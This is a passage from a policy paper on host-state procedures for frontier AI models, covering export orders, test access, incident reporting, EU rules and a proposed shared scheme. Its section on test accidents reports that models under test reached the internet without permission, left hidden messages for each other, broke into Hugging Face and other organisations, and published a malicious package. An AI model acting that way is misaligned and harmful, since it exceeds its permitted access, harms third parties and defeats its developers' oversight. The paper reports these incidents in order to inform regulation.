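The arrangement still differs from the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. The arrangement's threshold is classified and, as far as the public knows, it has no binding decision deadline and no right of appeal. Companies therefore face much of the burden of a licence without its protections. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic had reason to share that concern, because it was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". That does not show the June order was retaliation, and Conner accepts that another administration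 might legitimately have done something similar.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner, too, would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who should check the use of such a power, and less about whether the home government should have it.

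### British access to new models

In September 2026 a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard, which carried the report, says the administration apparently wanted to make sure American models were secure before partners received them. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

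There was a reasonable case for the request, because a foreign laboratory is one more place from which someone could steal a powerful model or learn how to misuse it. But the institute had tested Anthropic's models for years, and it is the best-funded government body of its kind. Keeping it out meant fewer skilled people would look for dangerous faults before the launch.

The administration reversed its position in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. He announced on the 12th that the institute would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a reporter asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

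Britain had no legal right to the models and could only ask for access, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it under Article 92 of the AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published power with the secret American threshold. But an American export order could conflict with a European demand. If the AI Office demanded a model's weights and the Commerce Department required a licence to release them to foreigners, the provider would risk a European fine for refusing the testers and criminal charges at home for admitting them. Inviting the testers to California would not help, because showing them the weights there could be a deemed export. The provider would probably refuse, and might withdraw the model from Europe to end the dispute.

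### Incident reports to the White House

In October the administration also told developers to report security incidents involving their models and to fix the cause. Its statement, issued by a White House working group called the Super Intelligence Force, described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the report of the statement did not specify how the government would check compliance or what the penalties would be.

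A statement of this kind is not a statute, and a court probably would not fine a company for ignoring it. After June, though, few developers would want to risk other action by the government. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

These reports go to Washington. If a similar fault affected the hospital in B, B's officials would learn of it only through their own reporting rules, the press or an American official who chose to tell them.

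### Effects on host-state procedures

Suppose B has done everything that a careful host state could do. The provider has notified B of its model and appointed a representative, B's laboratory has tested the model for three months, and B has authorised it for use in hospitals. A then orders the provider to stop serving foreigners. Within hours the model is unavailable in B, and the programmer's triage tool has stopped working in clinics across the country. Nobody has broken B's law, and B's authority cannot restore the service by reversing a decision of its own.

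Hospitals often expect important software to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Fable was unavailable for more than 18 days. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if a government orders it to suspend their services. This promise is valuable, but a lawsuit would not restore service immediately.

A copy of the model in a local data centre protects the hospital less than it seems to. The weights would still be of American origin, so the United States could require a licence before the cloud company transferred them to anyone else in B. An American cloud company would almost certainly comply with that requirement, even though the computers were in B and the hospital's contract was with a local subsidiary.

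Secrecy in A also undermines recognition. B might be willing to rely on American tests instead of repeating them, but it cannot judge a test whose threshold and results are classified. It would know only that the American government had let the provider release the model. That government is mainly concerned with cyberattacks and American security, so its consent is weak evidence that the model gives patients safe advice.

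The home state has reasons to use its power sparingly. William Reinsch, a former export control official, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on products such as satellites and night-vision equipment led buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop their own. Foreign customers who fear another sudden shutdown can likewise move to models with published weights or to a provider in another country. The risk of losing customers did not prevent the shutdown in the Anthropic case, but the commercial damage probably helped end the case quickly.

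To prepare for another restriction, B could require hospitals to keep a second model ready, preferably from a different home state, and to practise switching to it. EU law already requires banks to plan for the loss of an important technology supplier. B could also ask A to agree in advance that hospitals and emergency services will keep their access during a dispute, at least until they can change systems. The exemption of 26 June showed that the US government can exempt named users while it restricts everyone else, but the list took two weeks to appear and the organisations on it were American.

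## How the procedures fit frontier AI releases

B's procedures can fail even if A's government never interferes and the provider and B both follow every rule. Lawmakers designed most of these procedures for banks and telephone companies, whose services change slowly, do little harm before launch and stay under the company's control. Frontier models often differ in all three respects, and many people use them through a company that had no part in making them.

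### A filing for every release

Suppose ten providers each make 12 important releases a year and offer them in 30 states. If every state has its own procedure, the providers must submit

10 × 12 × 30 = 3,600

filings a year. If the states share one procedure, the providers submit only 10 × 12 = 120.

A shared form saves providers a great deal of paperwork, but by itself it saves the authorities no work. Governments would gain much more from sharing the tests. If officials in all 30 states still review every release, they carry out 3,600 reviews, which at 20 working days each (an invented figure) would take about 330 full-time specialists. If one authority reviewed each release for everyone, 11 specialists would be enough.

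Now suppose a review takes 30 days and the provider has a better model ready every 30 days. B approves January's model just as February's is ready. The hospital can use January's model while officials examine February's, but it is always one release behind. The delay matters little for summarising patient files. But if February's release repairs a security flaw, the hospital must keep using a model with a known flaw for another month. An authorisation scheme for frontier models would therefore need an exception for urgent repairs.

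Ten is a realistic number of frontier AI providers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) names five Chinese model families at or near the frontier, and there are about as many leading developers elsewhere. There are currently fewer than thirty separate procedures, because the EU's 27 members share the AI Office and most other countries require no filing.

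Release dates only partly support the assumption of one release a month. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was new on 10 April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions dates Claude Opus 4.7 to 16 April, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. The gaps of 6 and 54 days average 30, but if each review took 30 days, B's officials would have had two models to examine at once from 16 April to 10 May and none from mid-May to 9 June.

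OpenAI's major releases were further apart. It gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, and 61 days later it still described its Astra model as "upcoming". At six releases a year, the totals fall to 1,800 separate filings or 60 shared ones, and a 30-day review takes up half the time before the next release. But these dates leave out smaller updates, so the number of filings depends on which changes count as releases.

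Express authorisation is the least suited to this pace, especially if 30 states each require it. Notification is well suited because the provider does not have to wait. Licensing the company instead of each model would also work, but only if officials could tell when a new model went beyond what they had approved.

### Changes that need a new filing

The EU's approach favours the original developer, whose later improvements never create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the one-third compute test applies only to others who modify the model.

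Compute is also a poor measure of how much an outsider has changed a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that trained published models further on fairly small datasets. They used far less than a third of the original compute but quickly and materially changed what the models could do.

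Medical device regulators can approve software changes in advance. Suppose a manufacturer applies to the FDA to sell software that looks for strokes in brain scans. It can include a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress expressly authorised in 2022. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. It would still need a new review to make the software look for tumours.

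The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, but not for frontier models. The nearest equivalent for frontier models is a small exemption in the Code of Practice. Signatories do not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

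A frontier provider could file a plan that sets limits on future updates. If its current model completes 12% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, the plan might allow any update that scores below 20%, keeps the same safeguards and gives the model no new tools. An update that scored 14% would need only a short notice. One that scored 35%, or that could run programs on the hospital's computers, would need a full filing. Publishing the weights would also need a full filing, even if the model had not changed. If such plans covered nine of every 12 releases, the ten providers would make 30 full filings a year under a shared procedure.

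The comparison with medical devices has limits. Stroke software performs one task, so the manufacturer knows what to measure, but a general-purpose model may gain an ability that nobody thought to test. The provider would also run the tests that decide whether its model needs a new review, so officials would have to repeat a random selection of them and add new ones without warning.

### Accidents during testing

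In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. One was OpenAI, which in May and June had trained several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running one of these models began leaving messages for each other in an internal software store on 12 May. By 26 May an agent had used the store to reach the internet, which the company had not allowed.

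One team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own models until 20 July.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six runs its models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside tester. In one run Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it in about an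 hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that the company temporarily halted training.

In August, Meta disclosed a similar case, which also occurred during a test by Irregular, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had given the model live internet access without clearly telling it what uses were allowed.

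A procedure that starts when a model enters the market would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In an update of 28 July to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described that model as an internal prototype "never intended for public release". Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did reach customers, but filings at launch would not have revealed their accidents either, because the companies had not yet discovered them.

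### EU duties before release

Before a model reaches the market, the EU AI Act requires its provider to give notice of a large training run, appoint a representative if the provider is outside the Union, and have its technical documents ready. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run".

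But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which does not seem to fit a break-in. A company that never releases a model may therefore never owe these duties for it, though *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats the question as open.

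Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the Commission would not apply the Act during testing, but that it applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

The official's argument looks weak for OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never supplied it to anyone and so never placed it on the market. The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public file. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the Union, the exclusion for testing before market release no longer applied. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

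Reporting worked better than critics first thought. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. That partly answers Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. But Henna Virkkunen told ECO in November that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

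The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. Anthropic found its three cases on 24 July, so on that timetable its reports were due by 29 July, about three months after the first break-in. A shorter deadline would not have revealed the breaches sooner, because nobody was looking for them. A duty to monitor tests as they run would have helped more, and Anthropic has since said it will expand such monitoring.

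California's law covers internal use more clearly than the EU's, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death or injury. The closest other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes data might not qualify.

Authorisation at launch, a passport and recognition of another state's launch tests all come too late to prevent accidents that happen before a model is launched. Early notices and incident reports still help if the law also requires them for models that a company uses only internally.

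### Published weights

Once the hospital has downloaded a model's weights, B has no continuing service to suspend. A representative is not much use either, since the provider cannot change or switch off the hospital's copy.

Many of the most popular published models are Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser report figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes programmers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and copies of models that companies run on their own computers, so they don't show that Chinese models account for most AI use worldwide. Each request sent through OpenRouter goes to a company that runs the model on its servers. Officials could therefore suspend that company's service, although the company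 may not be the model's developer.

*オープンウエイトは審査対象外* (2026), from the Japanese technology site Cloud Watch, reported in August that the American review before release did not cover open-weight models, and called the dividing line strange. The framework was still secret two months later, so outsiders could not check this. The United States would struggle to make a Chinese developer take part in a voluntary review anyway. But for American developers, such an exclusion would put the lightest checks on the one kind of release that nobody can undo, and give a company that dislikes the review a reason to publish its weights.

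Published weights also protect users from being cut off by the developer's home state. On 13 June, the day after the American order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order probably influenced the advertising more than the product. The advertising was still accurate, because no government can switch off a copy that the hospital runs itself.

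Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used them to investigate the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". That is a good argument for publishing most models, but it is less convincing for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, because attackers can use it at once while hospitals may take months to repair their systems. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon match the abilities of the models involved in the July incident.

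For published weights, the useful procedures come before publication. An early notice lets officials ask for tests, and prior authorisation is most justified for the most dangerous models. The tests would have to cover the model without its safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can try to remove them. If a serious fault appears later, B can still order cloud companies to stop running the model and forbid its hospitals to use it, but it could not control private copies.

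### Companies between the provider and the user

Suppose a clinic in B buys the triage tool from the programmer in C. The programmer pays a cloud company for access to the model, and the cloud company pays the provider in A. If the tool tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home, the clinic, under its contract, can complain only to the programmer. The provider's representative may not know that the clinic exists. If the provider withdraws the model, the clinic may not find out until the tool stops working.

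The EU has created some ways to pass information along this chain. According to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a provider that signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days when a company like the programmer's makes a justified request for additional information. She can also use the AI Office's complaint channel.

The clinic can't use this channel, because it is only for companies that build systems on someone else's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about model providers' duties either. The clinic can still write to the AI Office informally, but it has to rely on the programmer or a national authority to take formal steps. Fourteen days is reasonable for a question about documents, but far too long if the clinic's tool may be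 sending heart patients home.

Providers rely on suppliers, including outside companies that test their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular, one such company. If providers had been required to name their testers in their notices, an authority that heard about Anthropic's accidents could have contacted Irregular's other clients the same day.

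Neither a representative for the model's provider nor a register that lists only models is therefore enough on its own. China requires a product to display the filing number of the model behind it, and a rule like this would partly solve the problem. The clinic could then look up the model and its provider without the programmer's help. Rules could also require each company in the chain to pass urgent warnings to its customers within a day.

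### A minimal shared procedure

Four of the surviving procedures could form a modest international scheme. The author devised this combination, and no government has adopted it, although each part has a precedent.

| Part | What the provider does | What the participating states do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice | Files before a large training run, and again before a release or a change outside its approved plan | Receive it through one portal | The EU-wide database of telecoms operators |
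| One reachable contact | Names someone who can pause the model at any hour | Name one office each | Contact offices under the EU AI Act |
| Shared test results | Gives one or two capable authorities access to the model | Receive the results and methods, then decide for themselves | Joint tests by government AI institutes |
| Common suspension procedure | Stops the service where ordered and warns its resellers | Give reasons, inform each other and review the order by a deadline | Urgent measures under the GDPR |

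The notice would cover models a company keeps for itself, because otherwise it would miss cases like OpenAI's prototype. It would name outside testers and major resellers and state whether the provider plans to publish the weights. At the rate in the earlier example, each state would receive no more than 120 notices a year, and most would need no reply.

The contact has to be a person with authority to act, not just an address. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who recommends emergency procedures, named contacts and agreed categories of incident. According to the article, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes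 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Another expert, Manoj Harjani, notes that private companies have no part in the proposed system. In the Hugging Face case, only the company whose agents were involved could have recognised them. If officials had called the contacts at ten leading developers on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI might have found the cause up to four days sooner.

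Sharing test results would save staff time and also inform regulators that have no access to a model. By May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while the European Commission still had no access to it, according to The Decoder. Under the shared scheme, the Commission could have read the British results. The AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements.

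Fewer tests also mean fewer chances for a model to escape. Suppose each set of hacking tests carries a 1% risk that the model reaches a real system, and that the risks are independent. If 30 states each run their own tests, the probability of at least one escape is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

With two sets of tests, the risk is about 2%. The 1% figure is invented, and a careful laboratory might do much better, but the incidents of 2026 show that it isn't safe to assume the risk is zero.

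Suppose health officials in B find on a Monday that the provider's model gives dangerous advice about chest pain. Under the suspension procedure, they call the contact, suspend the model's use for triage in B that day and send their reasons to the other states, which can choose whether to do the same. The provider warns the cloud company, which warns the programmer, who warns the clinics. The provider has three days to reply, and the order lapses after 14 days unless a second authority confirms the fault. The hospital can go on using the model to summarise files, because the fault does not affect that use.

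This assumes that the provider can stop the service for one use or in one country without stopping it everywhere. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that American lawmakers have proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks. A host state would usually need a more precise control. For published weights, the order would have to go to cloud companies and regulated users instead of the provider.

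States could join without adopting the same law, requiring licences for models or accepting each other's decisions, so the scheme requires much less of them than a passport or the certification of whole countries. B could ignore the shared test results and apply a stricter standard, but it would then need its own specialists and its hospitals would wait longer.

Testing before release is the part that depends most on the home state's cooperation. If A forbids the provider to share unreleased models, the other states can still require notices and contacts as a condition of serving their residents, and suspend the service. But they would have to test each model through its API after launch, while doctors were already using it.
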